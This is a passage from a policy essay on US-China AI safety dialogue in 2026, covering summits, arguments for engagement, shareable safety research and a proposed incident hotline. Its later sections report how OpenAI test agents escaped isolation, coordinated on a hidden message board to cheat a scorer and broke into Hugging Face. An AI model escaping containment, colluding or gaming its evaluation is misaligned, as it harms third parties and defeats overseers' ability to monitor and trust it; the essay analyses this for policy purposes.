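This meeting and the earlier ones seem to have produced no joint US-Chinese text on AI. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin did agree on one joint document in Shenzhen, but HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* relayed doubts that day about whether it was joint or only a Chinese statement. The Kremlin released it too, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’*.

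Mediafax's *Declarație comună după întâlnirea trilaterală Trump* lists the declaration's four points as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk. None concerns AI. On nuclear risk, the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue. They set no date for it, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration could have added a sentence committing all three leaders to the 2024 principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

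### Guardrails without "globalist regulation"

In his speech against stifling AI that day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But the same day he also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times. Fox News reported him saying that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint.

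A president can refuse to answer to a global regulator and still make an arrangement with one rival, especially if he can leave it at any time. American behaviour mostly fits this pattern. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership in February and agreed to a dialogue with China in September.

But Trump did not name any guardrails. He had said in September that he wanted to leave AI as it was, so he may just have been agreeing to please his host. Given this record, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect the United States to discuss incidents and testing but refuse to join an organisation based in Shanghai. Xi wants both the talks and the organisation. In July he called for shared global rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he called for coordination between the two countries.

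### The November exchange and the Miami summit

As of October, officials were expected to hold the next exchange around the APEC summit, according to VOA. In November, Bessent spoke about the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This went beyond the September texts, which mention only views on risks and benefits. He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel, and its details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja.

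As of November 21, no one had publicly confirmed that the exchange had taken place. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, which either government could have counted as the exchange, but neither did so publicly. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

The September summit also put the Board of Trade to work. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A meeting on AI could have been announced just as easily, so the lack of an announcement suggests that none has taken place.

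Expectations for the exchange were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Other experts would have counted it a success if the two sides had shared information about recent incidents and safety practices. The two governments had not arranged even this limited exchange by the end of November, so they would probably have trouble with anything more demanding.

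Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably focus on the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Neither government had announced an AI agreement for Miami by November 21. An agreement would most likely be part of the action plan for the whole relationship, which the Chinese side reported from Shenzhen along with a promise of more cooperation on AI.

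## Should the United States and its allies engage China on AI safety?

Even prominent American critics of the AI dialogue with China accept that it should exist. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, supports a dialogue limited to safety, though he expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. The subtitle of R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". The dispute is mostly about how much talks can achieve, what harm they might do and whether the United States should first build a much longer lead.

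### Reasons to talk

Most supporters start from the dangers both countries share. Their argument depends on three premises: accidents and misuse in one country can hurt people in the other, neither government can prevent this alone, and talks would help. Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, bases his case for talks between governments that remain competitors on the first two. McGuire largely accepts both premises when it comes to terrorists making biological weapons, and writes that, in the long term, "addressing these risks will require cooperation."

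The third premise needs more support. The Carnegie Endowment compares testing an AI model to crash-testing a car, but points out that AI tests in both countries are immature and follow no common standard. Developers also keep updating a model after release, and users discover new abilities in it. If testers in Shanghai found a dangerous ability that tests in California had missed, the Californian testers would want to know how.

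Another argument for engagement is that limits on American developers alone would shift the most dangerous work to China. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months. If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the Chinese would catch up in 12 to 18 months, and customers and investors would have good reason to move to them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) therefore called for the two governments to discuss a slower pace of AI development in their September talks.

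This argument assumes that Chinese developers can keep up their pace when they have less American progress to learn from. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. If the think tank IFP is right that distillation halves the American lead, Chinese progress would probably slow if American progress did. So the argument is weaker against a slowdown of a few months than against one that lasts years.

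Safer Chinese models would also benefit people outside China, because anyone who downloads a Chinese model gets its flaws along with its abilities. Sheehan wants Americans to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. He expects Americans to learn something in return, since Chinese researchers have been inventive with little compute and could make the next advance in testing. But sharing tests would make Chinese models safer only if developers there used what they learned, even when it delayed a release.

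Contact might also correct each side's worst assumptions about the other. Sheehan wants officials to gain confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, though he does not expect them to trust each other's promises. If a Chinese official claims to test for a danger, an American can ask how the test works and what it found, and the answers will often reveal how much serious thought went into it. The official could still be describing a test that no company has to pass. Contact might also confirm the worst assumption. If the Americans learned that nobody on the Chinese side tests for loss of control, they might race harder.

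The argument for engagement that would require the least from China is that the two governments need a communication channel before a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, the summary of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describes this as a need for "a habit of talking". In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how, without such a channel, either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A hotline requires little trust and no limits on AI, but it works only if someone with authority answers.

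### Could talks help China catch up?

McGuire thinks the Chinese government sees safety talks as "an opportunity to increase its access to technology". A safety exchange could provide some of that access. For example, to test whether a model can help make a virus, testers must know which steps are hard, and that knowledge is useful to someone training a model to do them. Sheehan accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can be hard to separate from building it. He would share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability, and would discuss only general approaches where the details are too risky to share.

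He gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. The meaning of these percentages depends on how one measures safety and capability.

If "2 percent more capable" means the improvement from 2 percent more compute, it is worth about three days. This is based on IFP's estimate that 16 times the compute is worth a lead of about 13 months, and it assumes that every doubling is worth the same. If the phrase instead means 2 percent more points on Epoch AI's index, a model with 150 points would gain 3. Epoch has equated 8 points with about four months, so the gain would be worth about six weeks, which would substantially help a developer that is six to nine months behind.

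The safety figure is just as ambiguous. If it means that each hour of use carries a quarter less risk of an accident, a company that responds by using the model a third more has the same total risk as before. The effect on safety also depends on who might cause the harm, because a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably lowers the risk of an accident but makes the agent more useful to a military hacker.

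Sheehan's trade is therefore good if the main danger is an accident, but it may be bad if the main danger is the Chinese state. McGuire expects Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI to become perhaps the greatest threat to American security, so he could reasonably refuse exchanges that Sheehan would accept. He and Sheehan should find it easier to agree on sharing methods that add almost no capability, such as ways to stop an agent from escaping a test environment.

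### Could China use talks to win chips or approval?

China might demand advanced chips in return for its cooperation. As evidence, McGuire cites the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats "who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips".

The record partly supports him. The Chinese side did object to American restrictions, but PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that both governments called the exchange constructive. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with the science ministry and the internet regulator in supporting roles. So China treated the meeting as diplomacy but brought agencies that know the subject.

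Sheehan replies that chips should not be on the agenda at all. Making AI safe takes sustained effort from people who want to do it, and he doubts that officials would make that effort as a half-hearted concession. If the Chinese side wants only concessions, he would end the talks. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the dialogue. In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its chip controls, which suggests that the two issues can be kept separate. But this will be hard while the dialogue is part of the trade talks.

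Some Americans also worry that talks would legitimize China's way of governing AI. If the two presidents jointly declared that AI must be controllable, Chinese officials could cite the declaration to defend rules that stop chatbots from discussing Tiananmen Square. This is a good reason to word statements carefully, but engineers can compare tests for cyberattacks without endorsing censorship. Sheehan rejects much of Chinese AI regulation as contrary to American values but still wants to learn from its system of registration and standards. Refusing to talk would also deprive China of little, because it already has AI partnerships with dozens of other countries.

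### Would the United States keep its promises alone?

A shared limit on AI might slow only the more open side. An American company that secretly broke it would risk leaks, lawsuits and a congressional investigation, while a Chinese company that broke it with its government's approval would risk much less. The R Street Institute argues that outsiders could not distinguish either violation from research that obeyed the limit. Naval treaties could limit the tonnage of warships, but a model's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can do.

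This objection is strong against a pause that nobody can verify, but weak against talks or ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. That is one blogger's rough estimate, and it does not cover a long pause by the United States alone.

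McGuire goes further and predicts that China would break an agreement that limited it. He writes that "any agreement would be impossible to verify" and that Chinese strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. He welcomes the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but does not see it as a model, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly forgo. The understanding on major military operations that Bessent described in November would be evidence against that claim if China confirmed it.

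MacCarthy and Schonander argue instead that each government wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons anyway, and that the two negotiated only the timing and venue of the 2024 statement. On this view, the United States would have no reason to regret its own restraint if China abandoned the policy. But talks are less valuable if each country does only what it would have done without the other. They can improve tests and prevent misunderstandings, but they cannot persuade either country to give up something it wants. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough.

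The objections apply differently to American allies. Britain has a government institute that can test Chinese models, and it has few advanced chips that China could demand in return. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so a Dutch delegation could face the same demands as an American one.

### Negotiating from a lead

McGuire's alternative is to make China want an agreement through what he calls "maximum pressure", in which the United States closes every loophole in its export controls and so extends its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He rejects both loosening chip controls, which would depend on Chinese goodwill, and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change minds in Beijing.

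McGuire expects that if a larger American lead made China's government see American AI as a profound threat, it would accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. He thinks it would then comply because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models. He expects the first talks only to build relationships, and leaves the agreement until after the lead has grown, so MacCarthy and Schonander are not quite fair when they criticise him for treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation.

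Anthropic also called for a longer lead in a May 2026 paper on how the competition might look in 2028. It argued that democracies must stay ahead because leading countries can shape the rules, and that the United States mainly has to avoid "squandering our advantage". A lead might also make Washington more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American position gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China.

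McGuire's bargain would require the United States to limit itself when it was furthest ahead and had least to fear from China. Chinese leaders might doubt that it would do so, and conclude that their best protection was to catch up. By contrast, the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) expects a narrower gap to put pressure on both governments to agree on red lines, because neither can let the other turn frontier AI into a weapon without knowing where those lines are.

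Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that pressure is useful but predicts that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then give up the threat in return for both countries slowing down. Sheehan and McGuire want to keep this kind of bargain out of the dialogue, but it would give China a slowdown by its rival, whereas maximum pressure mostly offers relief from fear.

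The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the pursuit of a democratic lead in AGI fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage; sabotage is one possibility. If AI becomes powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

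The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leading country pauses and the trailing country sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, that outcome disappears when the trailing country fears a catastrophe more, but not when it has fewer chips. If so, briefing Chinese scientists on what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face might achieve more than further chip controls. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and a chip shortage could still delay the sprint.

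### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for a democratic lead in AI since 2024 but has changed his mind about what to do with it. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) favourably describes the strategy in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Democracies would get ahead in AI and offer autocracies a share of the benefits in exchange for refraining from aggression. AI would then help information get past the censors, and Chinese people would eventually bring about democratic reform themselves. A Chinese official would probably read this as a peaceful plan to end Communist Party rule and find little in it to negotiate.

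In early 2025 DeepSeek released models close to the frontier. Amodei concluded that export controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk later quoted to him in an interview. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted that human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. He still wanted to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, but he ruled out democracies using mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people.

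Danger from AI itself became the main subject in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weak models of the time. He now supported one because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

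An Anthropic co-founder proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that these governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing take the lead. He therefore also supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

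In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the new incident channel but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with his position in September, when he made a full pause the highest level, unless he meant that level as a remote possibility.

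A longer lead would give the United States more time for safety work, so asking it to slow down and widen its lead is not necessarily contradictory, though The New Indian Express sees a contradiction. But unless China slows too, the present lead of six to nine months is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The lead of 18 to 24 months that McGuire hopes for would allow an extra year. Using that year would leave the United States with less of a lead to bargain with, so the two men support the same controls for purposes that partly conflict.

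Critics also object to Amodei's tone. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, but admits that the study did not cover political leaders. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting an AI cold war and notes that he described his position on China as "hawkish". Amodei also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back Chinese competitors, though this does not make his warnings false.

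### Chinese arguments about engaging the United States

Chinese supporters of talks value them partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Geopolitechs compares China's approach in 2024 to its climate talks with the United States, which dealt with a technical problem and also helped stabilise the wider relationship. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that experts guardedly welcomed the dialogue agreed in May 2026. China also has a safety interest in talks. The most capable agents are American, so an accident with one of them could easily reach Chinese networks, and China would benefit from an early warning.

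The opponents suspect, as Chinese state media do, that American calls for safety are meant to keep China behind. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a Global Times complaint about "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" in Amodei's plan. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after it reportedly filed to go public. An American plan that combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls gives this suspicion some support.

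Chinese opponents can also point to Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic instead set up a project to help organisations strengthen their defences, and that the project grew to 150 members in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese researcher might fairly ask why China should share its safety work with a country that withholds such a tool. Americans would answer that the same model could help Chinese hackers.

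Open-weight models could cause a similar dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to weaken its industry, especially while the American government encourages open models at home. Chinese sceptics and McGuire therefore both fear that the other side wants safety talks to gain an advantage.

### Questions that evidence could settle

The case for engaging China depends in large part on how much Chinese progress relies on American chips and models. If Chinese developers fall further behind whenever American companies block distillation or keep their best models in-house, the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement. If they keep up, a long slowdown would require China's participation, which makes the case for engagement much stronger.

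If McGuire's theory is right, Chinese officials will become more willing to discuss limits as China falls further behind. The lag has grown recently, so the next rounds of talks will be a small test of this, though trade disputes and chip controls will also affect them. If Chinese officials instead spend more on catching up and talk less, that would be evidence against the theory.

It would also help to know whether the Chinese government fears an AI catastrophe enough to act alone. The clearest sign would be a Chinese regulator delaying a valuable model because the model had failed a test for loss of control. Sheehan's approach of separate but parallel efforts depends on this kind of self-interest. Without it, China would need some other benefit from restraint, which would bring back the bargaining over chips that Sheehan wants to avoid.

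The risk of leaks is easier to study. Before sharing a safety technique, an American laboratory could apply it to a model, measure the change in safety and capability, and estimate how many weeks it would save a Chinese developer. Governments could test the effect of talks by asking their own analysts to rate the other side's safety work before and after each round. If the ratings never changed, or if Chinese delegations consistently lacked anyone who could explain a safety test, the talks would be doing little to correct either side's beliefs.

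## What can rivals do together without a binding agreement?

The United States and China can each make their own AI safer without signing an agreement. Under Sheehan's approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own AI whatever the other did, because its own security depends on it. The two would also meet to learn from each other. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within each country and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

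Suppose both governments worry about AI agents that escape during a test. An American agency could tell laboratories to isolate their test computers better, while a Chinese regulator could demand constant monitoring. Neither would need the other's consent, and comparing results would show both which method stops more escapes. This approach works much less well for precautions that would make a country lose its lead, since a government that fears falling behind is unlikely to take them alone.

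### Which work can rivals safely share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could backfire. It could make the best AI systems more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They look for these risks in four areas of research:

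| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the method only checks known claims | Possible, through chip designs or data-centre security | Hidden flaws that fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little, though states may steer standards |
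| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps small | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, hidden backdoors |
| Evaluations | Indirect at most | Real for methods that draw out a model's best performance | Real for subjects such as cyberattacks | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas any further or advise states to avoid the harder ones.

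A verification method checks a claim a developer has already made, such as the amount of compute used in a training run. An engineer who helps invent a better way to measure compute learns little about training a better model. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what the method will reveal, as the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the resolution of cameras on observation aircraft. A dishonest engineer could still build in a secret weakness and use it later to fake compliance. To reduce that risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

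A protocol is a written procedure, such as one for deciding when to stop a dangerous test. Writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. Politics is the bigger problem, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

Joint testing brings engineers much closer to the other side's systems. They may need special access to the model and to the computers that run the test, and a dishonest partner could tamper with either. Testers also use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, such as telling it to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which developers later built into some models. A Chinese developer who learned a technique like this during a safety test could use it the same week. Even a good measure of a dangerous ability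 gives a target to anyone trying to build it.

Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of working together and leave the benefits to later research. The two sides may also learn the least from the safest work, because a protocol that records what both already know gives neither new information. The exchange Sheehan values most, on tests of whether AI systems can discover pathogens or evade human control, belongs to the harder group. The pathogen test is riskier to share, since a test of whether an agent stops when told to would probably reveal much less.

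### What would each side hand over?

Rivals can exchange some testing methods without meeting, because companies publish what they learn. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity test that led to the attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the attack. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI also found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT.

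A laboratory in Hangzhou could apply both lessons by teaching agents to report when a task is impossible and by keeping ordinary safeguards on wherever a test allows. Neither step would make its models much better at anything else.

An official exchange would be more useful for results that companies prefer to keep private, such as how often a model hides its abilities. Government testers could describe the test and the scoring but withhold the techniques that draw out a model's best performance. But a leak could ruin the test, because a developer could then train a model to pass it.

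British and American institutes have already evaluated models jointly, but an American company is very unlikely to give Chinese testers similar access to an unreleased model. Testers in Beijing and Washington could instead download the same open-weight model, run the same test on their own computers and compare the scores. If the scores differed, one side's method would probably be missing something, and both could look for the cause without seeing each other's private models. Bucknall and colleagues also expect cooperation to help with testing in several languages. For example, a Chinese tester might notice that a safeguard that works in English fails in Cantonese. None of this would reveal much about the strongest American models, which are closed.

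Rivals could share threat information about criminals, new kinds of attack and flaws in common software. Xiao proposes notices about AI vulnerabilities, a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. But a government warned about an unfixed flaw also learns where to attack, so whoever finds the flaw should tell the software's maker first and the other government once a fix exists. A warning about a criminal gang is easier to share, but it may reveal how the sender watches the gang.

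### What have the unofficial dialogues produced?

The longest-running dialogue has mostly produced vocabulary. The Brookings Institution and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019 and issued three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary with American and Chinese definitions side by side, which they updated in January 2026, according to China Focus. An American official who proposes a rule for "frontier models" can use it to find out what a Chinese expert understands by the term, and neither country has to change its definitions. The exchange gives away almost no sensitive information, and it is useful given the trouble over "super intelligence" and the double meaning of *anquan*.

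The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than security specialists. They have met five times since October 2023, in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines, which covered dangers such as AI that copies itself autonomously. Participants in Venice chose verification as a subject for joint research, and those in Shanghai in July 2025 discussed AI systems that deceive people. In Singapore that same year, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed a statement on research priorities.

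Chinese and American researchers also work together without formal dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China became the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

It is hard to trace a change in either country's rules to any of these meetings. The China Focus essay, by a recent graduate in international relations, says this is because few people in Washington both attend the dialogues and brief Congress. The essay praises the glossary as more precise than either government's terms, but finds no route for its definitions to reach NIST, the American standards agency. It suggests that participants appoint contacts at NIST and at TC260, its rough Chinese counterpart for AI security standards.

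Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet. She wants them to be able to do so without worrying that it could make later travel or academic exchanges harder, and suggests meeting online or in other countries.

Unofficial groups might be most useful on subjects that officials cannot yet discuss. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants such a group to consider which other strategic weapons should fall under the 2024 principle of human control over nuclear weapons. He also wants both sides to divide nuclear decisions into steps and look for the risks AI adds at each one. Retired officers could do this for an imaginary country, without describing their own country's system.

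### How could an incident channel work?

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create an incident channel but did not define what counts as an incident. A working channel would need at least six things.

A government cannot tell a rival about AI incidents that its own companies have not reported to it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

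California already has such a law, SB 53. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. But Mission Local reported that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

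Triolo thinks a likely trigger for using the hotline is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would keep the hotline free for emergencies, but the warning would come only after the damage.

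Reporting every escape from a test would give more warning but produce many more notices. METR, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. So the governments could require an urgent notice when an agent enters someone else's system, and a regular summary of the escapes that companies stopped in time. California has a similar arrangement for risks from models that companies use internally. Large developers send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

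Each country needs an office that answers when the other calls. The person on duty must understand a technical log and be able to reach someone with the power to stop a company's test. Xiao points out that companies and universities have most of the expertise, while governments have the authority. CAISI in the United States and China's national cybersecurity emergency team are plausible hosts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so the offices would also need a direct line to them.

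**Rivals could agree on a form for the notice.** Bucknall and colleagues want protocols to settle in advance who gets what information. In a first notice, the sender could state what the agent did, whether it was still running, which outside systems it had entered and what the other side should look for, such as account names or server addresses. The sender should also say whether it suspects an accident during research or a deliberate attack with AI, a distinction Sisson draws, and how sure it is.

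Rival governments could aim to acknowledge each other's notices within an hour and give a first answer within six, even if that answer is only that they are still checking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only about 12 hours to go from first reading the company's secrets to running their own commands on its servers, so a reply the next day would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, though governments are slower.

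Triolo thinks a channel's survival in tense periods would depend on protecting sensitive data. Without a binding agreement, little would stop the government that receives a notice from passing it to its hackers. A sensible sender would therefore leave out unfixed flaws, the design of the model and the details of the test. Even a careful notice might reveal that a company has a very capable model it has not released, and both governments may find that disclosure hard to accept.

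### Would a channel have helped with the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did, for METR and Redwood Research, another American AI safety group. Summarising the results, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

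OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter account show who knew what before the attack became public:

| Date | What had happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents had reached the internet and were leaving each other messages | An internal team at OpenAI, at least in part |
| June 27 | An alert exposed agents in a cyber test that were using a shared software store to exchange messages and probe other systems | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
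| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the store, and their activity had made it crash | Security staff, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that had taken place between July 11 and 13 | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found the link | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

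Chan's threshold would probably never have required a notice. The agents took passwords, code and a limited amount of private data, but they did not shut down a hospital or anything like it.

Triolo's threshold would have required a notice, but a late one. As early as May 13, during a training run, an agent used someone else's Hugging Face login token, which it had found exposed online. OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed at the time. On July 20, it connected its agents to the July break-in. A 24-hour deadline for telling the American government would then have fallen on July 21, the day OpenAI told the public. Under California's 15-day limit, the deadline would have been August 4. Chinese officials could have learned about the attack sooner from OpenAI's website.

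Only a rule about escapes from tests would have produced an early warning. If on-call staff had reported their June 27 findings within 24 hours, the American government would have known 13 days before the break-in began. A report in late May would have given it about six weeks' warning. OpenAI's account of its initial response in July lists contacts with Hugging Face, other affected companies and outside advisers, but not with any government.

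Better monitoring might also have given some warning. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from this attack, so its claim is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a different one.

A notice on June 28 would have been far more useful in Washington than in Beijing. American officials could have asked OpenAI to stop the test. Chinese officials could have told their own laboratories to check similar tests, but they could not have fixed a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. OpenAI reported the first flaw to the maker on July 6, and the agents then found others. Beijing would also have learned from the notice that an unreleased American model could find new ways to break into widely used software, so an American official might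 well have refused to send it.

By July 21, Chinese officials could have asked companies to change any exposed Hugging Face passwords and search their records for the accounts that the agents had used. Hugging Face no longer needed help to stop the attack, since it had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI made the connection, KQED reports. Xiao adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Anyone can download such a model, so this help required no agreement between governments.

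The channel would have mattered much more if the agents had broken into a Chinese company. Chinese investigators would have seen an attack from American computers, and nobody in the United States could have explained it until July 20. The channel would have been most useful for asking questions. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents used for storage. If Chinese investigators had sent details like these to an American office, it could have asked OpenAI to check them, and OpenAI might have found the answer within hours.

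The real case suggests that this can work. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, and did not discover the link. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack. Within a day, this small exchange connected the two companies' investigations without either having to explain how the attack worked.

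A Chinese official would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer, because a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company had failed to act on several warnings. A foreign government that had just suffered such an attack would probably struggle to believe that those failures were innocent.

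## What would binding limits on AI look like?

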